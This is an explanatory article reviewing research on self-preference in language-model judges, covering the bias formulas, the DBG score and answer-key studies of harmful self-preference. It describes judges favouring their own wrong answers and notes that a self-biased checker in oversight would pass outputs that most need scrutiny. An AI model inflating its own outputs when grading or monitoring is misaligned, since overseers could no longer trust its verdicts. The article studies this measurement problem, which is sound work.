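# Self-preference in language-model judges: bias towards their own answers, or noise on hard problems?

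## How models judge their own answers, and why they might prefer them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first used these models to answer questions, and since 2023 they have also widely used them to grade answers, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer.

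One of the answers a judge evaluates is often its own, and many studies report that judges then lean towards it. Self-preference means that a judge chooses or overrates its own answer, whatever the cause. Narcissism is self-preference that arises because the answer is the judge's own. A judge can show self-preference without narcissism, since a judge that grades badly will sometimes overrate its own bad answers. Much of the research on self-preference is an attempt to distinguish narcissism from such grading errors.

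### From two answers to a number

Most of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons. Suppose two models each write a short paragraph answering the question of whether Venice, Toronto or Halifax, Nova Scotia, lies furthest north. (The answer is Venice.) One model will later act as the judge; the other is the reference model, whose answer competes with the judge's own. The experimenter then opens a new conversation with the judge and shows it the question and both paragraphs under neutral headings, without saying which model wrote which. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used prompts of this kind in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the judge had to answer with one letter: A, B, or T for a tie. On news summaries, it had to answer with only "1" or "2".

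Before a model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could emit, so the experimenter can see which answer the judge favoured and how strongly. Suppose the judge's own paragraph comes first and the token "A" gets a probability of 0.9. The experimenter swaps the paragraphs and asks again, and the token "B", which now stands for the judge's own paragraph, gets 0.5. The mean, 0.7, is the judge's score for its own answer on this question. Roytburg and colleagues write this score as s_J(x, o_J, o_R), the probability that judge J votes for its own output o_J over the reference model's output o_R on question x. The judge's overall self-preference score is the average of s_J over all questions.

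The second run is needed because many judges favour an answer for its position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured this bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and asking three judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%; Claude-v1 chose the first answer 75.0% of the time. They acknowledge that the test is hard, since even people sometimes cannot tell such answers apart, but this difficulty makes it useful for showing that something other than content decides the verdict when the content gives a judge little to go on. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found the same problem with summaries by different authors: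 GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

Averaging the two orders cancels a constant pull towards one side, but it also hides the difference between a judge that always picks the first answer and one that picks at random. The first judge gives its own answer 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so both judges average 0.5. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a win only when the same answer won in both orders and calling everything else a tie. Neither rule makes the judge better at judging, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that position swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on adversarial items from LLMBar, a test set for judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that handle images as well as text are still sensitive to order, to widely varying degrees.

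### What the verdicts are for

Model judges were first used in benchmarks, because human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes in the first turn of their test conversations, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. A benchmark whose judge prefers its own answers would rank that judge's model too high, and perhaps closely related models too.

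Developers also use verdicts in training. In reward modelling, a training algorithm makes outputs with higher scores more likely. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and ranks outputs against a written list of principles. A judge that overrates its own writing would push the trained model to imitate that writing, including its mistakes. The bias is most worrying in oversight, where one model checks another's work and the two may be copies of the same system. A biased checker would be most inclined to pass the outputs that most need a second look.

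### Early reports

Zheng and colleagues called the behaviour "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology. They compared the win rate each judge gave each model with the win rate people gave it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers had little data, so they drew no firm conclusion. They also noted that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is still a problem for the field.

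A few months later, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 automatic evaluators on summaries of news articles, 500 from each of two collections. Each evaluator scored a summary by the log-probability of its text rather than by giving a verdict. The score was the sum of log p(h_t | h_<t, S), where h_t is the next token of the summary, h_<t is everything before it and S is the source article. Scores were highest when the same underlying model had written the summary, most clearly when the evaluator had no human-written summary for comparison. This is weaker evidence of narcissism than the title suggests, because a model tends to write text to which it gives high probability, so a score based on that probability will favour the model's own text almost automatically.

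### Five explanations for one vote

If the record in the three-cities example shows only that the judge voted for its own answer, at least five sources of self-preference could explain the vote. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the sources of self-preference as still contested.

A judge may prefer its own answer because it is right, as when the judge wrote "Venice", the reference model wrote "Halifax", and the correct answer was Venice. Chae and colleagues show how a preference for better answers can look like bias. Their ten judges scored sets of story elements that the same ten models had picked from a fixed list. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the other models' sets on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's sets near the top. Positive self-preference disappeared once the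 analysis allowed for the quality of the sets and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches a different result on medical answers. It compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer, and every judge in its Real-POCQi comparison ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. That comparison rules out quality as an explanation but not honest error, because a judge that mistakes its own wrong answer for the right one will also rank it higher than outside judges do.

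An oracle label is the verdict that the experimenter takes as true, whether it comes from an answer key, a code test, human raters or a panel of other models. It separates cases where the judge's own answer was better from cases where it wasn't. Suppose the judge wrote "Halifax", the reference model wrote "Venice", and the correct answer is "Venice". If the judge votes for its own answer, that vote is a mistake, and something other than the answer's quality has to explain it.

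The judge may favour its own paragraph because it recognises the writing as its own. The prompt names no author, but the style may reveal who wrote it. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from that of others. Panickssery and colleagues, who trained models to alter this ability, define it separately from self-preference, since a model can prefer text it generated without recognising it.

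Alternatively, the judge may favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attribute self-preference to this familiarity. On their account, the judge prefers the Halifax paragraph because of its phrasing, and would also prefer a person's paragraph phrased the same way. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists related findings, including that judges favour models of their own family and models that behave like them. This would be expected if the text of these models is only somewhat less familiar to the judge than its own, although the preference could also arise because they share the judge's mistakes.

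A judge can favour its own wrong answer without being sensitive to style, because it may make the same mistake when judging as when answering. For example, it may give "Halifax" a high probability whenever it is asked which of the cities is furthest north, a natural error because Canada is colder than Italy. It would then write "Halifax" as its own answer and vote for "Halifax" whoever wrote it.

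Alternatively, the judge's answer, "Halifax", may have been a guess. In that case the judge cannot tell which of the two paragraphs is right, so it votes at random or follows a surface feature such as length or a confident tone. Roytburg and colleagues compare this to a student who could not solve a free-response problem and now sees it as multiple choice. The student may guess or fall back on a shallow rule.

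These four accounts predict different results when the experimenter changes who wrote the wrong answer or which wrong city it names. The table gives the expected probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer when the alternative is "Venice".

| What drives the vote | The judge's own "Halifax" | Another model's "Halifax" | Another model's "Toronto" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of its own text | High | Lower | Lower |
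| Familiar text | High | High only if the wording is familiar | High only if the wording is familiar |
| Belief in the wrong answer | High | High | Lower |
| No idea | Near one half, or wherever surface cues push it | The same, given similar surface cues | The same, given similar surface cues |

Roytburg and colleagues built a control that replaces the judge's own answer with another model's equally wrong answer. This control mostly mixes the last two columns.

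### Which of these is narcissism

Only recognition is clearly narcissistic. Familiarity is a borderline case, because the judge doesn't favour the text for being its own, yet its own text benefits more than most other text does, and the damage to a leaderboard would look the same. It isn't useful to call a judge narcissistic when it believes the answer is Halifax or cannot tell what the answer is. Roytburg and colleagues avoid the question of mechanism by defining the bias through its outcome, as the "excess probability" that a judge favours its own inferior output over a similarly inferior one from another model. That definition covers both recognition and familiarity, and it can also cover belief if the other model's answer is wrong in a different way.

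A judge can vote for a wrong answer because it holds a false belief or because it doesn't know the answer. A judge that believes the answer is Halifax will vote for it nearly every time, so asking again does not help. A judge that has no idea produces noise. Over many such questions it picks its own wrong answer about half the time, and on a single question its vote may change with the order of the paragraphs. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) makes a different distinction, between judgment error, where a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality, and judgment bias, where irrelevant features change the verdict while quality stays fixed. Votes from false belief and random guesses are both judgment errors. If the judge guesses by length, that is a bias, but not one towards its own answers as such.

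There is good evidence that confident, shared errors are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors among judges too. It gave language-model judges 84 cases in which a different type of evaluator had been most confidently wrong, and 242 of the 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated the mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. These figures show that models' mistakes often cluster on a particular wrong answer,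 which pure guessing would not produce, but none of them measures a judge's votes on its own answers.

Shared error can also affect the oracle label when a panel of models supplies it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If most of the panel also thought that Halifax was furthest north, the judge's mistake would count as a correct vote.

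A firm vote does not prove belief, however. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, consistently gave overconfident probabilities. A judge with no knowledge of the cities can also vote firmly if it strongly prefers long answers. *Judging the Judges* found that three of its judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will favour its own because of their length, not because it wrote them.

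A judge can also misjudge answers to a problem it is able to solve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions. In one example, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. When they had the judge solve each problem first and then showed it that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3 in 20. This method depends on the judge's solution being right. A judge that had guessed "Halifax" would be given that guess as the reference, which would turn noise into a confident error.

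## How an unbiased but unreliable judge can appear to favour itself

An experimenter with oracle labels can look for self-preference by comparing how often a judge votes for its own answers with how often those answers were better. A judge that votes for its own answers in 68% of comparisons when they were better in only 60% has a surplus of 8 percentage points. This may reflect self-preference, but ordinary mistakes can also produce a surplus without any preference. If the judge writes good answers, mistakes can produce a deficit instead.

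### Two kinds of error in one number

Roytburg and colleagues write the self-preference score, the average of s_J over all questions, as SP. Let Y = 1 when the oracle label favours the judge's own answer over the reference model's, and Y = 0 when it favours the reference model's. The share of questions with Y = 1 is the judge's win rate, Acc. The abbreviation stands for accuracy, but the quantity is relative, since the same judge has a high Acc against a weak reference model and a low one against a strong one. The bias is then

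Bias = SP − Acc.

A hard item is a question with Y = 0, and an easy item is a question with Y = 1. The wrong self-vote rate is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer on hard items. Roytburg and colleagues call this rate illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) and equate it with a measure known elsewhere as harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP). Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same average on easy items. Thus ILSP = E[s_J | Y = 0] and LSP = E[s_J | Y = 1], where E stands for the average. A perfect judge has an ILSP of 0 and an LSP of 1.

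Every question is either hard or easy, so SP is a weighted average of the two rates: SP = Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. Subtracting Acc from both sides gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP).

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term "unearned credit" and the second "unrecognized merit". Suppose a judge's answers win 60 of 100 comparisons, and the judge has an ILSP of 0.5 and an LSP of 0.8. It gives itself 20 undeserved votes on the 40 hard items. On the 60 easy items, where it deserves every vote, it gives itself 48 and misses 12. The bias is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08, which is the 8 points in the opening example.

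A very different judge, which always recognises its own better answers (LSP = 1) and votes for its own worse ones 20% of the time, also has a bias of 0.08. A judge with zero bias can still make many errors. If it wins half its comparisons and gets 30% of both hard and easy items wrong, the undeserved votes it gives itself exactly cancel the deserved ones it misses.

### A judge with no favourite

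Suppose a judge has no preference for its own answers but picks the worse answer with probability e on every question, whoever wrote it. The derivation that follows is original here, though it only substitutes into the formula above. On hard items the judge's own answer is the worse one, so ILSP = e. On easy items its own answer is the better one, so LSP = 1 − e. Then

Bias = (1 − Acc)·e − Acc·e = e(1 − 2·Acc).

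With e = 0.4, a judge whose answers win 20% of comparisons has a measured bias of +0.24, and one whose answers win 80% has a measured bias of −0.24. Weak models therefore appear to favour their own answers and strong models appear to favour their opponents' answers, although neither has any preference.

| Error rate e | Own answers win 20% | Own answers win 50% | Own answers win 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
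| 0.1 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | +0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 (coin flip) | +0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

A weak model loses most of its comparisons, so when it judges them, its random errors favour its own answers more often than they count against them. In 100 comparisons with a 20% win rate and e = 0.4, the judge gives itself 32 undeserved votes and misses only 8 deserved ones. The apparent bias also depends on the opponent. If an experimenter tests ten equally unreliable judges against one strong reference model, the ranking by apparent bias will be the reverse of the ranking by answer quality.

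Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the same distortion in judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. The share marked correct is too high when few answers are correct and too low when most are. In their example, the judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones, so the share is too high until 75% of the answers are correct and too low beyond that. They do not apply this to self-preference, but their formula becomes the decomposition above if "correct" is read as "the judge's own answer is better". A judge with an ILSP of 0.3 and an LSP of 0.9 would therefore show a positive bias whenever its own answers were better in fewer than three quarters of its comparisons.

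Lee and colleagues also correct the distortion, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. In this notation, the corrected win rate is (SP − ILSP)/(LSP − ILSP). To detect self-preference this way, an experimenter would have to measure the two error rates on pairs that exclude the judge's own answers, because rates measured on its own answers already include any self-preference. Even then, the correction works badly for poor judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With e = 0.4 the denominator is 0.2, so a sampling error of 2 points in SP becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected win rate. For a coin flip the denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined.

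### When the errors fall mostly on hard items

Real judges are unlikely to err at the same rate on every question. A question counts as hard because the judge's own answer lost, and a model that couldn't answer a question well is probably also worse at grading answers to it. A judge that guesses on hard questions and errs 20% of the time on easy ones, again with no preference for itself, has an ILSP of 0.5 and an LSP of 0.8, as in the worked example. At a win rate of 60%, it therefore shows a bias of +0.08. The bias turns negative only when the judge wins more than about 71% of its comparisons, so fairly strong models can also appear to favour themselves.

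But a judge that does favour itself can produce the same figures. Suppose that without self-preference it would err 35% of the time on every question, and that self-preference adds 0.15 to the probability that it votes for its own answer. Its ILSP is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 and its LSP is 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8. SP, Acc, ILSP and LSP are all the same for this judge as for the one that guesses on hard items, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two. The experimenter needs other data, such as the judge's votes for equally bad answers from other models.

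This is also why the wrong self-vote rate alone does not establish bias. An unbiased judge never votes for its own inferior answer only if it makes no mistakes. A judge that flips a coin does so 50% of the time, as does one that always picks whichever answer comes first.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, is a real example. On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests, Roytburg and colleagues found that it gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8% and voted for other models' inferior answers at almost the same rate. Without that comparison, the first figure could be mistaken for self-preference.

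A rate well above 50% is harder to explain by guessing. Qwen2.5-32B reached 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though this could still be because it had learned something false or because it favours long answers. A judge with a rate below 50% can also be biased towards itself. For example, a judge that picks its own bad answers 30% of the time, but would pick another model's bad answers only 10% of the time, substantially favours its own.

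### Other measures, other verdicts

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses a measure that uniform error cannot inflate. It adapts a fairness standard that requires an automated classifier to recognise deserving cases equally often in every group. The measure is how often the judge agrees with people when they preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees when they preferred the other answer. In the notation above, this is LSP − (1 − ILSP), or LSP + ILSP − 1. If the judge errs at rate e whichever answer people preferred, the result is (1 − e) + e − 1 = 0, whatever its win rate.

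The choice of measure matters a lot for GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's own answer in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. People preferred the other answer in 278 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or 42.5%. The difference of 0.52 is the highest of the eight judges in the study. Yet SP − Acc for the same votes is only about +0.02, because across all 2,238 comparisons GPT-4 gave itself 160 undeserved votes and missed 108 deserved ones. People preferred its answers so often that hard items carry little weight in SP − Acc.

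Uniform error cannot explain the 0.52, so that figure is better evidence of self-preference than a positive SP − Acc would be for a weak model. It is not conclusive, because errors may have been more common on GPT-4's losses for other reasons. A model that wins 88% of its comparisons may lose mainly the close ones, where any judge does worse. Mistakes by the human raters would also make up a larger share of its losses than of its wins. If the raters had mislabelled just 5% of all the comparisons at random, about 100 of GPT-4's 278 apparent losses would really have been wins, and GPT-4 would have been right to vote for itself in those cases.

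Scores on a rating scale also depend on how strict the judge is. In its medical comparison, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared judges' marks for the same answer and found that Terra, one of two GPT models, had the most negative score bias, at −0.75 on a scale from 0 to 5. Yet Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. A strict grader would produce both results if it gave low marks to every answer but slightly higher ones to its own.

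The study therefore relies mainly on ranks, which do not depend on how generously a judge uses the scale. Its estimates of rank bias range from +0.32 to +2.94 places and are largest for the two GPT judges, whose answers were second and fourth best overall. Random error in Terra's own rankings would have pulled its good answers down towards the middle, so it cannot explain a positive estimate. Random error in the outside judges' rankings could explain some of it, because it would lower the ranks against which Terra's own rankings are compared.

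### The model behind the DBG score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, derive their measure from an explicit model of how a judge votes. In the model, the judge scores each answer by its true quality and adds a bias b to the score of its own answer only. Let δ be the quality gap, meaning the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the other answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the difference in scores into a probability:

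P(vote for own answer) = σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An unbiased "gold" judge would vote for the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all questions. It has the same form as SP − Acc, with the gold judge's votes in place of the oracle's win rate. In practice, Chen and colleagues use the combined verdict of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the gold judge.

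The score measures b only under several assumptions. If b is small, the score is approximately the average of σ′(δ)·b, where σ′(δ) is the steepness of the sigmoid at δ. If b is also nearly uncorrelated with the quality gap, this average is roughly the average steepness times the average bias, so the score is proportional to the average bias. The biases of the three gold models must also be small or roughly cancel out. Even then, the same b affects the score less when one answer is much better than the other, because the sigmoid is about 2.4 times as steep at δ = 0 as at δ = 2 or −2.

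The more serious difficulty is that the model has no term for poor judgement. When b = 0, the judge votes exactly like the gold judge, so every systematic departure from the gold judge has to count as bias. The missing term is a slope a on the quality gap:

P(vote for own answer) = σ(a·δ + b).

A slope of 1 gives the original model, and a slope of 0 describes a judge that ignores quality. The table shows the probability that each of four hypothetical judges votes for its own answer.

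| Judge | Own answer much worse (δ = −2) | Equal quality (δ = 0) | Own answer much better (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold judge (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Poor judge, no self-bias (a = 0.2, b = 0) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Good judge, self-biased (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Poor judge, self-biased (a = 0.2, b = 1) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

For a weak model whose answers are usually much worse, the poor judge without self-bias exceeds the gold judge by 0.28, while the good judge that favours itself exceeds it by only 0.15. The score would therefore wrongly rank the unbiased judge as the more self-biased of the two. For a strong model, the poor judge falls 0.28 short of the gold judge and appears biased against its own answers.

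It is easy to calculate how much bias the original model would wrongly infer. It has to explain a vote of σ(a·δ + b) by some apparent bias b′ for which δ + b′ = a·δ + b, so

b′ = b − (1 − a)·δ.

For the poor judge with b = 0, a = 0.2 and δ = −2, the apparent bias is 1.6. The apparent bias also falls steadily as δ rises, which violates the assumption that bias has little correlation with quality.

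There is good evidence that slopes differ between judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, fit a slope for each judge in a model of this kind, without a self-bias term, and find that treating all judges as equally reliable distorts rankings of models. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fits a similar parameter and finds that it correlates at 0.72 with how well each judge's rankings of summaries matched human ratings. The estimates come from agreement among the judges, not from known right answers, so a steep slope does not prove that a judge is correct, as Xu and colleagues point out.

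*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) fits a slope and a constant for each judge. The constant measures a tendency to favour whichever answer the experimenter has labelled A, so it would capture self-preference only if A were always the judge's own answer. With that labelling, the experimenter could look at pairs of equal quality, where the slope has no effect and only b can move the vote away from one half. Such pairs are hard to find, because an oracle label usually records which answer was better but not by how much.

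Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers detect faint signals, separates the same two quantities with less information. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to models deciding whether to act. For a judge's votes, the corresponding formulas are

d′ = z(LSP) − z(ILSP) and c = −½·(z(LSP) + z(ILSP)),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the judge tells its better answers from its worse ones, and a negative criterion c means that it leans towards itself. Uniform error gives c = 0 at any win rate. GPT-4's votes give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.9, which would make it a fairly good judge with a strong lean. These formulas assume that the judge's evidence is equally noisy on hard and easy items, so they cannot rule out the judge that simply guesses on hard ones.

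### Counting votes instead of probabilities

Chen and colleagues calculate the DBG score from verdicts, although their model uses probabilities. They average the judge's probabilities over the two orders and then give a full vote to the answer with the higher average. They argue that this is a good approximation when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but an undecided judge's probabilities are not.

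Rounding helps a judge that is hesitant but leans the right way. If it gives its own answers 0.4 when they are worse and 0.6 when they are better, every rounded verdict is correct. But rounding can mislead when a judge mostly follows position. Suppose the judge's own answer gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.06 when it comes second. The average is 0.505, so rounding gives that answer the whole vote. If this happened on every question, SP would be 50.5% but the judge's win rate by its own verdicts would be 100%. Even a slight preference for longer answers could push the average above 0.5 each time, although Chen and colleagues reduce that risk by limiting answer length.

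Chen and colleagues report a DBG score of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1% for the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, both paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The small model's wrong self-vote rate of 49.8% comes from the same pairing. A judge choosing at random would score 41.7% if the gold judge gave the model 8.3% of the wins, so a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad could get this score without favouring itself. The value of e(1 − 2·Acc) would also fall with size if larger models err less as judges and lose less often to Llama.

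Uniform error would make QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, pick itself less often, because its answers are usually better. The gold judge rated it the winner in 92.4% of comparisons, and it picked itself in 93.0%. With an error rate of 10%, it would have picked itself in only about 84%. Either QwQ-32B made very few mistakes on these lopsided pairs, or a preference for its own answers offset its mistakes.

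## Checking judges against known right answers

An answer key shows which answers are correct without relying on any model's opinion. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used answer keys and code tests to check eleven judges in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. They are a different team from the one led by Zhi-Yuan Chen, which devised the DBG score.

### Eleven judges and seven opponents

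The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven reference models, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from three benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and the team graded each solution by matching its final answer to the correct one. The team also drew 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. MBPP+ contains short programming tasks, and a solution counted as correct if its code passed the task's tests.

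The judge saw each pair in both orders and answered "A", "B" or "T" for a tie. If the two verdicts agreed, that was the result. If one was a tie and the other picked an answer, the picked answer won, and if the two picked different answers, the result was a tie. Under this rule, the result never favours the judge's own answer if the judge always picks the first one shown, and favours it a quarter of the time, rather than half, if the judge picks at random and never declares a tie.

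Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured how accurately models judged questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. Judging accuracy correlated strongly with the judge's own accuracy at answering the questions, with coefficients of 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. They conclude that models that are better at answering questions are generally better judges.

But part of this correlation is automatic, because every pair contained one of the judge's own answers. A judge that always chose its own answer would be correct whenever that answer was correct, so its judging accuracy would rise with its task accuracy. The results against different opponents suggest that this matters. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B judged 93.9% of its comparisons with Llama-3.2-1B correctly but only 42.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. Pairs of answers from two other models would have tested its judging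 ability more directly.

### Votes the judge deserved

Stronger models also voted for themselves more often. The correlation between task accuracy and the share of self-votes was 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+. To measure how many of these votes were deserved, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues calculated the legitimate self-preference ratio, which is the fraction of a judge's self-votes, on questions with exactly one right answer, where the judge's own answer was right. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, they report a ratio of 96.57% in the text and 97.3% in the full results. Its ratio was 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+.

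These figures show that good answers explain much of the self-preference of strong models. They do not show that the judges were fair. In the notation of the previous section, with each average taken over questions that have exactly one right answer, the ratio against a single opponent is

Acc·LSP / (Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP).

A judge that ignores quality votes for itself equally often on easy and hard items. LSP then equals ILSP, and the ratio reduces to Acc, the judge's win rate. A model that wins 97% of these comparisons would therefore score 97% whether it always voted for itself or chose at random by flipping a coin.

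As this would suggest, the ratio depends heavily on the opponent. Against Llama-3.2-1B, 92.7% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-votes on MMLU were legitimate. Against GPT-4o, a stronger opponent, only 45.0% were legitimate on MMLU and 40.0% on MBPP+.

### Votes it did not deserve

The more informative measure is the harmful self-preference propensity, or HSPP. For each reference model, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues took the questions that the reference model answered correctly and the judge answered incorrectly, and calculated how often the judge still voted for itself:

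HSPP = the average, over reference models, of (self-votes on hard items ÷ hard items).

This measure is close to the wrong self-vote rate, but it counts verdicts, whereas Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities. It also gives every reference model equal weight.

Qwen2.5-72B had an HSPP of 86% on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. These votes went to answers that were wrong according to the answer key, so better answers cannot fully explain self-preference. However, the prompt for MATH500 and MMLU asked about the "quality" of the answers, and a judge might give credit to a clear explanation that ends in a wrong result. The prompt for MBPP+, a coding test, asked which function was more accurate, and the same model's HSPP there was lower, at 62.7%.

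The 86% is also less reliable than it looks. It averages seven rates: 53.3% against GPT-4o, 50.0% against Mistral-Small, and 100% against each of the other five models. The rates of 100% probably rest on very few problems, because weak models seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong. Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 98.8% of its decidable comparisons with Mistral-7B. There were at most 500 of these, so it made at most six mistakes. If it got every hard item wrong, there were at most six hard items. The same reasoning gives at most ten hard items against Llama-3.2-1B.

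That calculation assumes that the accuracy and the HSPP come from the same verdicts, which is uncertain because some of the published figures conflict. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B voted for itself on 1.2% of the 500 problems, or six. But its reported HSPP for the same comparison is 57.9%, which requires at least 11 self-votes, on 19 hard items. For Qwen2.5-72B against Phi-3.5, the HSPP and the legitimate ratio are both 100%. An HSPP of 100% means that it voted for its own wrong answer on every hard item, but a legitimate ratio of 100% means that it never did so.

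The team may have calculated HSPP from forced choices without ties, although the only voting rule the paper describes is a different one. A judge that picks at random would have an HSPP of 25% under the published rule and 50% under forced choice. Llama-3.1-70B's 39.4% on MATH500 is therefore above chance under the published rule but below it under forced choice. Qwen2.5-72B's averages are above chance under either rule.

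HSPP also depends on the opponent. On MMLU, ten of the eleven judges voted for their own wrong answers more often against Llama-3.2-1B than against GPT-4o, usually by a wide margin. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate was 100% against Llama-3.2-1B and 20.7% against GPT-4o. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues told the models to guess when they couldn't determine the answer, so a very small model will have picked some right letters by luck and explained them badly. A judge that compares explanations would reject those answers even if another model had written the alternative. A judge's preference for its own text could also contribute, but it would have to be weak enough for GPT-4o's better explanations to overcome it.

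Like the wrong self-vote rate, HSPP alone cannot distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from poor judging, because the answer key shows that the judge made a mistake but not why.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In the results so far, the judges gave their verdicts immediately. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues also had five of the judges write out their reasoning first, and they tested five models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Each DeepSeek model was built on a model of the same family and size as one of the five judges. On MATH500, the ordinary judges wrote about 100 to 240 tokens before their verdicts, and the reasoning models wrote about 800 to 1,470.

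The table averages the published HSPP values over the five models in each condition.

| Test | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

HSPP fell at each step for every model on every test. The largest overall drop was on MBPP+, from 65.4% for Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning to 12.9% for the long-reasoning model of the same size. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B went from 56.9% to 19.3% with short reasoning alone.

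The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is cleaner than the comparison with long reasoning, because the same model judges the same answers in both conditions. Some of the changes seem to rest on few problems, though. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 72.7% to 9.1%, which would fit a change from 8 self-votes to 1 on 11 problems. The long-reasoning judges are different models, and they judge answers they wrote themselves. They got different questions wrong, so their lower HSPP may partly reflect a different set of hard items.

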